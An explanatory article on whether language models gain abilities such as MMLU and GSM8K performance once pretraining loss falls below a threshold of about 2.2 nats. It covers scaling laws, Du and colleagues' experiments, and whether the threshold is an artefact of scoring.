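# Pretraining loss thresholds as predictors of when language models gain abilities

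## What is pretraining loss, and why measure abilities against it?

Pretraining loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of ordinary text. Developers track it throughout training, and it usually falls smoothly. On some tests of ability, however, a model does no better than guessing for a long stretch of training before it starts to improve. Research since 2024 has tied the start of that improvement to a particular value of the loss, called the *loss threshold* for that test.

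### From probabilities to nats

Before a language model receives text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which are short chunks such as common words, parts of rarer words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which an algorithm runs through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to raise the probability the model assigns to the token that came next.

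The loss on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. If a model gives the correct tokens of a four-token sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, the losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 4.61 nats, and the average is 2.25. More than half of the total comes from the last token. Raising *e* to the power of the average loss gives the *perplexity*, which is about 9.5 here. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among nine or ten equally likely tokens. When the average loss falls by 0.1 nats, the typical probability of the correct token rises by a factor of about 1.1.

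These figures are per token, so they depend on how the tokenizer cuts the text. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, and one with a smaller vocabulary starts lower without having learned anything. Researchers therefore often convert the loss to *bits per byte*, dividing by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for everyone:

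$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{loss in nats per token}}{\ln 2}$$

*The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large public text dataset of the same name, reports 0.29335 tokens per byte for OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer. With that tokenizer, a loss of 2.2 nats per token is about 0.93 bits per byte. If another tokenizer split the same text into longer pieces, say 0.25 tokens per byte, the same 0.93 bits per byte would be about 2.58 nats per token.

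Converting loss to bits per byte helps less than many papers assume when comparing models with different tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculated bits per byte for untrained models that give every token equal probability. If the measure were neutral, these models would all score the same. But on English web text, the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte. It is therefore safest to compare models that use the same tokenizer.

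Comparing losses also requires using the same text, because some text is much easier to predict. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind's Chinchilla had a loss of 0.337 bits per byte on the computer code in The Pile, 0.667 on web pages and 1.111 on mathematics problems. Researchers therefore measure loss on a *validation set*, a fixed body of text that they keep out of training. The one in *Byte Language Models* (2026) contains 18,523 documents from web pages, books, Reddit, code, Wikipedia and other sources. When a model sees each training text only once, its smoothed training loss is a fair substitute for validation loss.

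### How loss falls as training grows

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted the form that most later work uses:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Each shrinks as a power of its variable. The constant *E* is the *irreducible loss*, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself. No predictor, however large, can be certain which word follows "She opened the door and saw".

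Hoffmann and colleagues put *E* at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the formula and got 1.82. They traced the discrepancy to rounding and to a fitting procedure that stopped too early. Their refitted formula has *A* = 482 and *α* = 0.3478 in the model-size term, and *B* = 2,085 and *β* = 0.3658 in the data term.

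For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97 nats. The model's limited size and limited data each account for about 0.08 nats of that, and the floor accounts for the rest.

Training *compute*, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training, is roughly 6*ND*. For a given compute budget, the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the corrected formula gives a loss of 2.2 nats at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, 2.1 at about 2 × 10²² and 2.0 at about 2.5 × 10²³. Lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes between five and six times as much compute, and lowering it from 2.1 to 2.0 takes more than eleven times as much. This factor keeps growing as the loss nears the floor.

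Developers often depart from the ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget, and that a small model trained for much longer is cheaper to run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's smaller Llama 3 models in the same way. This matters for loss thresholds because a small model with a long training run can reach the same loss as a large model with a short one.

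Loss can be hard to forecast for runs much larger than those used to fit the formula. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the original formula to the lower-compute runs in the Chinchilla data and found that its predictions got worse on runs with up to 50 times the compute. Their own formula, which also accounts for the number of examples per training step, did better at up to 1,000 times the compute, though on models of no more than 2 billion parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found no usable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, but got an accurate one with 256. They warn that even then, small errors compound when the law is extrapolated to larger models.

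### The two tests

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the set, which students collected from practice exams and similar sources. Each question has four options, so the *chance level*, the score expected from guessing, is 25%. Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models scored slightly lower, at 22.95%, because they always picked the first option, which is right that often. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 90%.

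The tests used *few-shot prompting*, in which the input contains up to five questions with their answers, followed by a new question, and the model continues the text. The model's parameters do not change. In zero-shot prompting, the input has no worked examples. The tester takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

The other test, GSM8K, is a set of about 8,500 school math word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues assembled at OpenAI and described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). One problem asks how many hair clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The solution takes two steps (24, then 72), and problems in the set take between two and eight, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). The model has to write out the final number and gets credit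 only for an exact match. Because there are no options to pick from, the chance level is practically zero. Testers usually add worked solutions to the prompt so that the model writes its steps before its answer, which is called chain-of-thought prompting.

A test result describes one model at one point in its training, specified by its checkpoint, its seed and any finetuning. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved partway through training, so one run produces a series of models of the same size with falling loss. A *seed* is the random number that sets a model's starting parameters and often the order of its data. Runs that differ only in seed can end with somewhat different scores. *Finetuning* is further training after pretraining, on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can raise scores considerably, so loss thresholds normally refer to models that have only been pretrained.

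### Emergence by size, and its trouble

Hendrycks and colleagues ran MMLU on four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%. The version with 175 billion scored 43.9%, a jump that the smaller versions' scores gave no reason to expect.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) calls this the most widely used definition in the academic literature. On a plot against model size or compute, the score for an emergent ability stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring.

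The critical scale varied between model families. Wei and colleagues reported that three-digit addition and subtraction appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, but in Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of tests, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near chance despite having used more compute. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, and said that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed.

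The best-known case of a smaller model beating a larger one came in 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, a family of models much smaller than GPT-3 but trained on far more text. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter version scored 46.9% on MMLU, three points above GPT-3, with less than a tenth of its parameters. The table compares these two models with Chinchilla and Gopher, an older DeepMind model that used about the same compute as Chinchilla. The last column shows the result of applying Besiroglu and colleagues' formula to each model's size and token count.

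| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (6*ND*), FLOPs | MMLU | Loss from formula, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9% | 2.01 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 46.9% | 2.05 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | about 60% | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.5% | 1.97 |

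Size fails to predict which model scores higher in either pair, and compute fails in the first. Loss works for the DeepMind pair, where the smaller model has the lower loss and the higher score. For LLaMA-13B and GPT-3, the formula gets the order wrong, but it is only a rough guide there because its constants come from DeepMind's text and tokenizer. The developers' own loss figures aren't directly comparable either, because the two models used different tokenizers and training text. LLaMA-13B is therefore strong evidence against measuring abilities by size, but rather weak evidence for measuring them by loss.

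### Loss as the yardstick

Wei and colleagues had already looked at loss in passing, plotting MMLU scores for Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. The curves looked much like those against compute, because perplexity and compute moved together in those models. Du, Zeng and colleagues made loss the main measure in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower pretraining loss. Under the scaling law, the same compute can produce different losses depending on how developers split it between model size and data. They therefore argue that loss is a better measure of how much a model has learned than size, data or compute. In their own models, MMLU and GSM8K scores began to rise when loss fell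 to about 2.2.

Loss and test scores have a simple link, and Du and colleagues are careful about its limits. The probability that a model gives to a correct answer is exactly *e* to the power of minus its loss on that answer. But pretraining loss is an average over every token in the training text, most of which has nothing to do with the test questions, and the loss on a particular answer may not change with it. The claim that the two correspond is empirical, and by October 2026 Lourie and colleagues were treating it as a working assumption for models that share the same pretraining data.

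If the claim holds, developers could measure the threshold for an ability in models they already have, forecast the loss curve of a planned larger model, and find where in training the curve will cross the threshold. This would give them an amount of compute, which they could convert to a date using the training schedule. The date is very sensitive to errors in the threshold. With the corrected formula and 20 tokens per parameter, a team that put the threshold at 2.1 nats when it was really 2.0 would expect the ability after less than a tenth of the compute it actually takes.

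## What did the experiments that proposed loss thresholds find?

In a paper published at NeurIPS 2024, Du and colleagues found that language models of different sizes get the same test scores when they have the same pretraining loss. On four of the twelve main tests, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token.

An earlier paper, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), followed Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, through their training. Perplexity strongly predicted scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, regardless of model size. Du and colleagues later trained their own models so that they could hold the data and tokenizer fixed, and used more kinds of tests. They also looked for the loss at which scores rise above chance.

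### The models and the tests

Most of the evidence comes from three long training runs. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or around 70 checkpoints for each of the smaller models and 58 for the largest. By the 6*ND* rule, the runs took about 2.7 × 10²², 1.1 × 10²³ and 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs. The largest run used 2,048 GPUs for 20 days.

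They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch to the end of their learning rate schedules, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 billion to 500 billion tokens, to check whether the link between loss and scores also holds for finished models. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it over the course of a run so that it reaches its minimum at the last planned token. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run still has a high learning rate, and its loss is somewhat worse than that of a model whose run was planned to end there.

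Du and colleagues kept everything else the same as far as possible. The training text had four English tokens for every Chinese one. The English part was 80% web pages and 10% computer code, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia, research papers and a question-and-answer site. All the models used the same tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 65,000, and the same architecture, a slight variant of LLaMA's. Loss was measured on the training text itself, which is reasonable here because 93.4% of the text was never repeated.

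The twelve tests form six pairs, each with one English and one Chinese test of the same kind. The table shows Spearman correlations between score and loss across the checkpoints of the three long runs. A value of −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score.

| What the test asks for | English test | Chinese test | Scores start to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, with no text to look them up in | TriviaQA, −0.996 | NLPCC-KBQA, −0.984 | From the start |
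| The likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | HellaSwag, −0.996 | ClozeT, −0.986 | From the start |
| Answers about a given article | RACE, −0.977 | C3, −0.988 | From the start |
| The noun a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande, −0.978 | CLUEWSC, −0.947 | From the start |
| Answers to exam questions | MMLU, −0.804 | C-Eval, −0.831 | At a loss of about 2.2 |
| Solutions to math word problems | GSM8K, −0.975 | GSM8K-Chinese, −0.948 | At a loss of about 2.2 |

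### One curve for all sizes

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the checkpoints of all three long runs fell on a single curve for each test. On TriviaQA, for example, they could not tell the points of two differently sized models apart at a loss of 2.0. Among the 28 smaller models, those with equal loss also had about equal scores, regardless of how the compute had been split between model size and data.

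The three long runs gave separate curves on most tests when scores were plotted against compute. The scaling law from the previous section shows why. At 2.7 × 10²² FLOPs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model has been trained on all of its 3 trillion tokens, the 6-billion one on 750 billion, and the 32-billion one on about 140 billion. Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the formula predicts losses of 2.19, 2.11 and 2.10, respectively. The smallest model has the highest loss for the same compute because its size limits how far its loss can fall.

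This comparison puts compute at a slight disadvantage. The compute plots contain only the three long runs, where nearly every point is an unfinished checkpoint with its learning rate still high, so they don't show the best score achievable with a given amount of compute. The 28 finished models would have made a fairer test. Du and colleagues also judged the compute plots by eye and gave no correlations for them. Still, the advantage of loss over compute is expected from the scaling law, and the eight tests that improve from the start provide a lot of data to support it.

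A single loss, averaged over both languages, predicted the Chinese scores as well as the English ones, even though only a fifth of the tokens were Chinese. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the models learn the two languages in much the same way during training. If so, the average predicts scores well partly because the losses on the two languages fall together, and there is reason to expect that only while the mixture of training text stays fixed.

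Two families of models from other developers gave similar results. For LLaMA, Du and colleagues read losses and scores off the plots in Touvron and colleagues' paper, covering four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters and six tests of knowledge and common sense. Most points fell on one trend, but the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss during the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the original plots distorted the early points, but they had no checkpoints to test this. The other family, Pythia, has public checkpoints, so they could compute the loss themselves. Pythia models of four sizes, from 1.4 billion to 12 billion parameters, fell on one curve on all six tests.

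### The bend at 2.2

MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese counterpart of MMLU), GSM8K and the Chinese translation of GSM8K behaved differently. On MMLU, accuracy stayed around 25% at losses above 2.2. Below 2.2, it rose as loss fell, reaching roughly 60% at a loss of about 1.75. GSM8K scores rose from almost zero to about 40% over the same range of loss. Du and colleagues also found the same change in trend on MMLU and C-Eval when they used two continuous metrics.

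The 1.5-billion-parameter models are the clearest evidence against explaining this by size. Those trained on up to 500 billion tokens ended near chance on all four tests, but the one trained on 3 trillion tokens scored above chance. Wei and colleagues had found that MMLU scores rose well above chance only at 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, in models with 70 billion to 280 billion parameters. Du and colleagues' model scored above chance with less than a tenth of that compute and less than a fortieth of the parameters.

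The curve bends at a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues report that scores climb gradually once the loss is low enough, although Berti and colleagues describe the improvement as abrupt. A bend can look like a jump when the available models are far apart in size. GPT-3's jump on MMLU came between two versions that differed 13-fold in parameters, with no intermediate sizes between them.

Du and colleagues then tested three BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier work had reported abilities emerging with model size: unscrambling words, modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), and transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet. They left out a fourth, detecting figures of speech, because its test set was too small to give steady scores. All three curves had a visible tipping point. The paper doesn't give the loss at each one, so the results support the existence of thresholds but don't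 show whether these tasks share the threshold of 2.2.

### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

Du and colleagues turn their definition of emergence, an ability absent at higher loss and present at lower loss, into a formula for a score that they have rescaled so that guessing gives zero. For MMLU, one could subtract 25 points from the accuracy and divide by 75. With *L* for the loss and *η* for the threshold,

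$$\text{rescaled score} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *f* is some function that rises as the loss falls. The formula leaves *f* open, and Du and colleagues did not fit *η* statistically. They read it off the plots.

Read literally, the verbal definition covers nearly every ability. For example, an untrained model, with a loss near 11, can't answer TriviaQA questions, so that ability is also absent at high loss and present at low loss. When Du and colleagues say that eight tests improve "from the very beginning", they mean from the highest losses they plotted, which are around 3. Those tests may have thresholds at higher losses. MMLU and GSM8K differ in that their thresholds fall within the range that Du and colleagues could observe.

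The definition also accounts for the older observation that abilities appear at a certain model size. When the number of training tokens is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters *N* as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}$$

Here *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that amount of data, and *N*₀ and *α*<sub>N</sub> are fitted constants. The score is above chance when *L*(*N*) is less than *η*. Subtracting *L*<sub>∞</sub> from both sides gives

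$$\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N} < \eta - L_\infty$$

and taking the root and solving for *N* gives

$$N > N_0 \, (\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

Models below this size score at chance, and above it, scores rise with size. Wei and colleagues called this pattern emergence.

The required model size depends heavily on the amount of training data, because more data lowers *L*<sub>∞</sub>. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model trained on 30 billion tokens would need about 90 billion parameters to get below 2.2 nats. With 100 billion tokens it would need about 7 billion, with 300 billion tokens about 3 billion, and with 3 trillion tokens about 1.3 billion. With fewer than roughly 17 billion tokens, no model would be large enough, because *L*<sub>∞</sub> would be above the threshold. This helps to explain why the critical size differed so much between GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM,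 though differences in their training text will have mattered too.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the formula does not match Du and colleagues' models. For a model with 6 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.15, which should be past the threshold, but the model Du and colleagues trained to that specification still scored near chance. The derivation also adds no evidence, since it only restates a loss threshold as a size threshold and relies on the claim that scores depend on loss alone.

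### How much rests on three runs

None of the 28 smaller models scored above chance at a loss higher than the threshold. Such a score, at a loss of 2.4 for example, would have refuted the threshold. But these models all ended at losses of about 2.2 or higher, so they could not show what happens to scores below the threshold. The evidence that scores start to climb at the same loss in models of different sizes comes from three training runs.

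By the same scaling formula, the 32-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of 2.2 after about 40 billion tokens, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model after about 1.7 trillion. If scores on the four tests began to rise at the same loss in both models, the number of training tokens can't be what triggers the rise. Compute is harder to rule out because, by the formula, all three models would reach that loss at between about 4 × 10²¹ and 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs, a range of less than a factor of four. The runs therefore separate loss from compute much less clearly at the threshold than over the full course of training.

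The nearly 200 checkpoints are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because checkpoints from one run share a seed and a data order, and anything peculiar to that run affects them all. Du and colleagues say in their NeurIPS checklist that they report no error bars because repeating the training would cost too much. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes on synthetic tasks such as counting. Near the size at which an ability appeared, the runs split into a group that had it and a group that lacked it. If large language models behave this way, a second 6-billion-parameter run might have started to beat chance at a noticeably different loss.

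The LLaMA and Pythia results support the single curve but provide no evidence about the bend, where scores start to rise above chance. The largest Pythia model never got above chance on MMLU or GSM8K. LLaMA did, but Meta had released no intermediate checkpoints and no curves for those two tests, so the loss at which its scores started to rise was unknown.

Outsiders could not simply repeat the experiment either, because the training text contains proprietary material that Du and colleagues could not release. They promised to release checkpoints of the smaller models, but those models never crossed the threshold. Their plots stop at models with 32 billion parameters, though the team also had larger ones. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a report on the GLM models by a wider group that includes all four members of the team, restates the loss-threshold result and mentions models with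 66 billion and 130 billion parameters, which the team used to check its observations and fit its own scaling laws.

I think the single curve is well supported for models trained on one mixture of text, while the common threshold is a plausible interpretation of a small number of runs.

### Four tests, one threshold

Du and colleagues call it surprising that the four thresholds are all around 2.2, given how much the tests differ in language, format and subject. If a threshold marks the point at which a model has learned enough for a particular task, there is no obvious reason why exam questions on law and word problems about hair clips should share one.

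The choice of tests explains part of the coincidence. GSM8K-Chinese contains GSM8K's word problems, translated by machine and proofread by people. C-Eval, like MMLU, consists of four-option exam questions. Since the models seem to learn English and Chinese at a similar pace, one would expect each pair to share a threshold. This doesn't explain why the exams and the word problems also share one.

The agreement may also be looser than it sounds. A threshold read off a plot as "about 2.2" could lie between 2.15 and 2.25, and by the scaling formula, a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter needs more than four times as much compute to reach the lower figure as the higher one. The gaps in loss between checkpoints are also widest where checkpoints matter most, early in a run, because loss falls fastest then. By the same formula, the first two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model are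 about 0.06 nats apart. Scores also vary by chance, so on C-Eval, which had 1,346 questions, a score must rise by more than two points to stand out clearly from guessing, compared with less than one point on MMLU, which had 14,042.

The correlations in the table suggest that the thresholds differed. Suppose that scores were pure noise at losses above the threshold and followed loss perfectly below it. The Spearman correlation would then be about −(1 − *p*³), where *p* is the share of checkpoints with a loss above the threshold. All the tests used the same checkpoints, so a common threshold should give a common *p*. MMLU's −0.804 gives a *p* of 0.58, and GSM8K's −0.975 gives 0.29. This model is crude, and extra noise in the MMLU scores could explain some of the gap. But GSM8K scores seem to have begun following loss at a higher loss than MMLU scores did, perhaps with a handful of correct answers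 out of 1,319, which would be hard to distinguish from zero on a plot.

Averaging may also tend to give broad tests similar thresholds. MMLU's average starts to rise once a model improves on the easiest subjects, and GSM8K's starts to rise once a model improves on the shortest problems. The threshold for the whole test therefore mostly reflects its easiest part, and the harder parts could have much lower loss thresholds that don't show in the average.

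Du and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups of tests to difficulty. RACE and MMLU both use multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, but only RACE scores rise from the start. RACE supplies the article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know it. This comparison counts against the explanation that the models first had to learn to answer with a letter, since that should have held back RACE scores as well. Difficulty explains why some thresholds are lower than others, but not why two kinds of hard test should have the same one.

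Later work suggests that loss thresholds differ by task. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) took up Du and colleagues' question with small models on an artificial task, recalling sequences from earlier in the input. Larger models acquired the abilities needed for the task after fewer training examples, but, as in the earlier work, models of different sizes acquired each ability at nearly the same loss. Two closely related abilities had different thresholds, one at a loss of about 0.065 and the other at slightly more than 0.1. These values can't be compared with losses in nats per token of text. In one comparison, the smallest model's threshold differed from the others' by about 0.02, which is large relative to 0.065.

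*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which language models master a range of tasks. When mastery meant a score of 0.5, the orders agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.86 over 36 pairs of models. This would be unlikely if most tasks shared a loss threshold, because their order would then be random. But when mastery meant reaching half of a model's own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair it was only 0.09. The evidence about loss thresholds is also indirect, because reaching a fixed score is different from first scoring above chance.

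Thresholds vary between tests even in Du and colleagues' own data. Eight of the tests improved from the start, so any thresholds they have must lie at losses well above 2.2. The threshold of 2.2 shared by the other four is best taken as a coarse measurement of tests that are about equally hard.

### Where the number applies

The threshold of 2.2 is specific to one mixture of text and one tokenizer. Du and colleagues say that losses of models trained on different corpora are not directly comparable, and suggest measuring all models on a public validation set, with a correction for vocabulary size. In their plots, for example, the Pythia models' losses on The Pile ran from about 1.9 down to 1.6, far below 2.2, but even the largest model was at chance on MMLU. *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) had already found that perplexity tracks few-shot scores within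 a training run but predicts them poorly across models trained on different corpora.

Du and colleagues also note that they tested only standard Transformers, the usual architecture for language models. This excluded mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. They add that their own models and LLaMA were all trained with the same algorithm, AdamW.

The most important limit for forecasting is that the formula gives every model above the loss threshold a rescaled score of zero, whatever the values of *η* and *f*. If a set of models all perform at chance, their accuracy therefore cannot show where the threshold lies or how steeply scores will climb beyond it. Du and colleagues likewise conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot reveal these abilities. They also write that their results, together with scaling laws, make it possible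 to predict the compute needed for a given level of performance. That prediction works only once some model has crossed the threshold, a restriction that later experiments with the OpenLLaMA models tried to get around. Du and colleagues also caution that lower losses may not bring any further tipping points.

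## Is the threshold a product of how answers are scored?

The threshold is partly a product of scoring. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden gain, and it may account for the whole threshold on GSM8K. On MMLU, the threshold remains when researchers replace accuracy with scores that change gradually. Some other measures improve while accuracy is still at chance, but they mostly track how well a model predicts text that looks like an answer, which it can learn before it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

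### How harsh scoring hides progress

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported emergent abilities come from the researcher's choice of metric. On their account, a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, and the metric turns this rise into a jump.

Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and earns credit only if all 10 are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. The last column of the table applies this to a test with 1,319 questions, the same number as in GSM8K's test set.

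| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers fully right | Fully right answers out of 1,319 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% | 142 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | 460 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% | 790 |

If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, and token errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes an average of three wrong tokens per answer and adds 11 points to the score. Raising it further to 0.95 removes only one and a half more wrong tokens but adds 49 points.

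The same relation holds in terms of loss. If ℓ is the model's loss per token of the answer, then *p* = *e*<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and for an answer of *n* tokens

$$\text{exact match} = e^{-n\ell}$$

This curve is smooth, so there is no loss at which the ability begins. At high losses the score is just too close to zero to detect. On a test with 100 questions, a model that gets each token right half the time would score exactly zero about nine times in ten. Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge, so the formula is only a rough guide.

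They tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or changes needed to correct the answer. On that measure, performance improved steadily with size. They also generated many more test problems and found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. This is their most convincing result because it reveals the hidden progress without changing the metric. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

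Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation because the answer is a single letter, though the scoring is still all-or-nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes such cases with a hidden score, *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, where *s* is the model's scale. The model passes once *z* exceeds a cutoff, so the result jumps from 0 to 1 even though *z* grows steadily.

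That explains a jump on one question. But MMLU accuracy is an average over thousands of questions, and if the model starts answering them correctly at different points, the average rises gradually from the start. There must also be another reason why it stays flat before rising. One possible reason, discussed in a later section, is opposing trends on easy and hard questions.

### How many reported cases does this explain?

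Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also looked for a pattern across BIG-Bench, which has 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under one of two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This fits their explanation, but the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics.

They also ran an automatic search, using a score that divides the full range of a model family's results by the typical change between consecutive model sizes. At most five of the 39 metrics showed any emergence. Berti and colleagues object that the search counted only scores above 100, which they call stringent. That cutoff does seem high, since GPT-3's jump on MMLU would score about 17. A curve that stays at chance and then climbs gradually, as in Du and colleagues' plots, could score even lower. The search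 was designed to find jumps, so it provides little evidence about curves that bend this way.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deliberately produced apparent emergence in image models, for example by giving networks credit only when they classified several images in a row correctly. This shows that a metric can create a jump, though not that it did so in any particular language model. They limit their own conclusion in the same way, writing that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages but that their paper does not show that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

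### Does the bend survive continuous metrics?

Du and colleagues tested whether the argument also applies to their loss threshold by rescoring their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Like accuracy, it began to rise above the guessing level only once the loss had fallen to about 2.2.

The other was the Brier score, for which lower is better. For each question, it is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Unlike the other metrics, the Brier score also improved at losses above 2.2. At first sight, this is the early progress that accuracy did not show.

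Du and colleagues reply that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

on every question. A model that always names option A with certainty scores 0 when A is correct. When another option is correct, it scores 1 for the probability it wrongly gave to A and 1 for the probability it failed to give to the correct option, a total of 2. Since A is correct a quarter of the time, the average is 1.5. Neither model takes any account of the question, but one scores twice as well as the other.

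The same calculation works for any model that gives the options fixed probabilities *q*₁ to *q*₄ regardless of the question. Each option is correct a quarter of the time, so it contributes ¼(1 − *q*)² + ¾*q*² on average, which equals ¼ − ½*q* + *q*². Adding up the four options gives

$$\text{average Brier score} = \frac{1}{2} + q_1^2 + q_2^2 + q_3^2 + q_4^2$$

A model that assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to the four letters on every question scores 1.02. As these fixed probabilities become more equal, the score falls towards its minimum of 0.75. A model can therefore go from 1.5 to 0.75 just by no longer favouring one letter. To get below 0.75, it has to vary its probabilities with the question, shifting them towards the correct answer. In Du and colleagues' models, the Brier score fell below 0.75 only after the loss had crossed the threshold.

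Du and colleagues go too far in saying that no improvement at Brier scores above 0.75 is real. Consider an overconfident model that gives 90% to its favourite option on each four-option question, splits the rest evenly and is right 40% of the time. It clearly does better than chance, but its Brier score is 1.05. The average probability it gives the correct option would show the improvement, at 0.38 instead of 0.25. Du and colleagues' models showed no such advantage before the threshold, so their conclusion stands, but both metrics are needed to support it.

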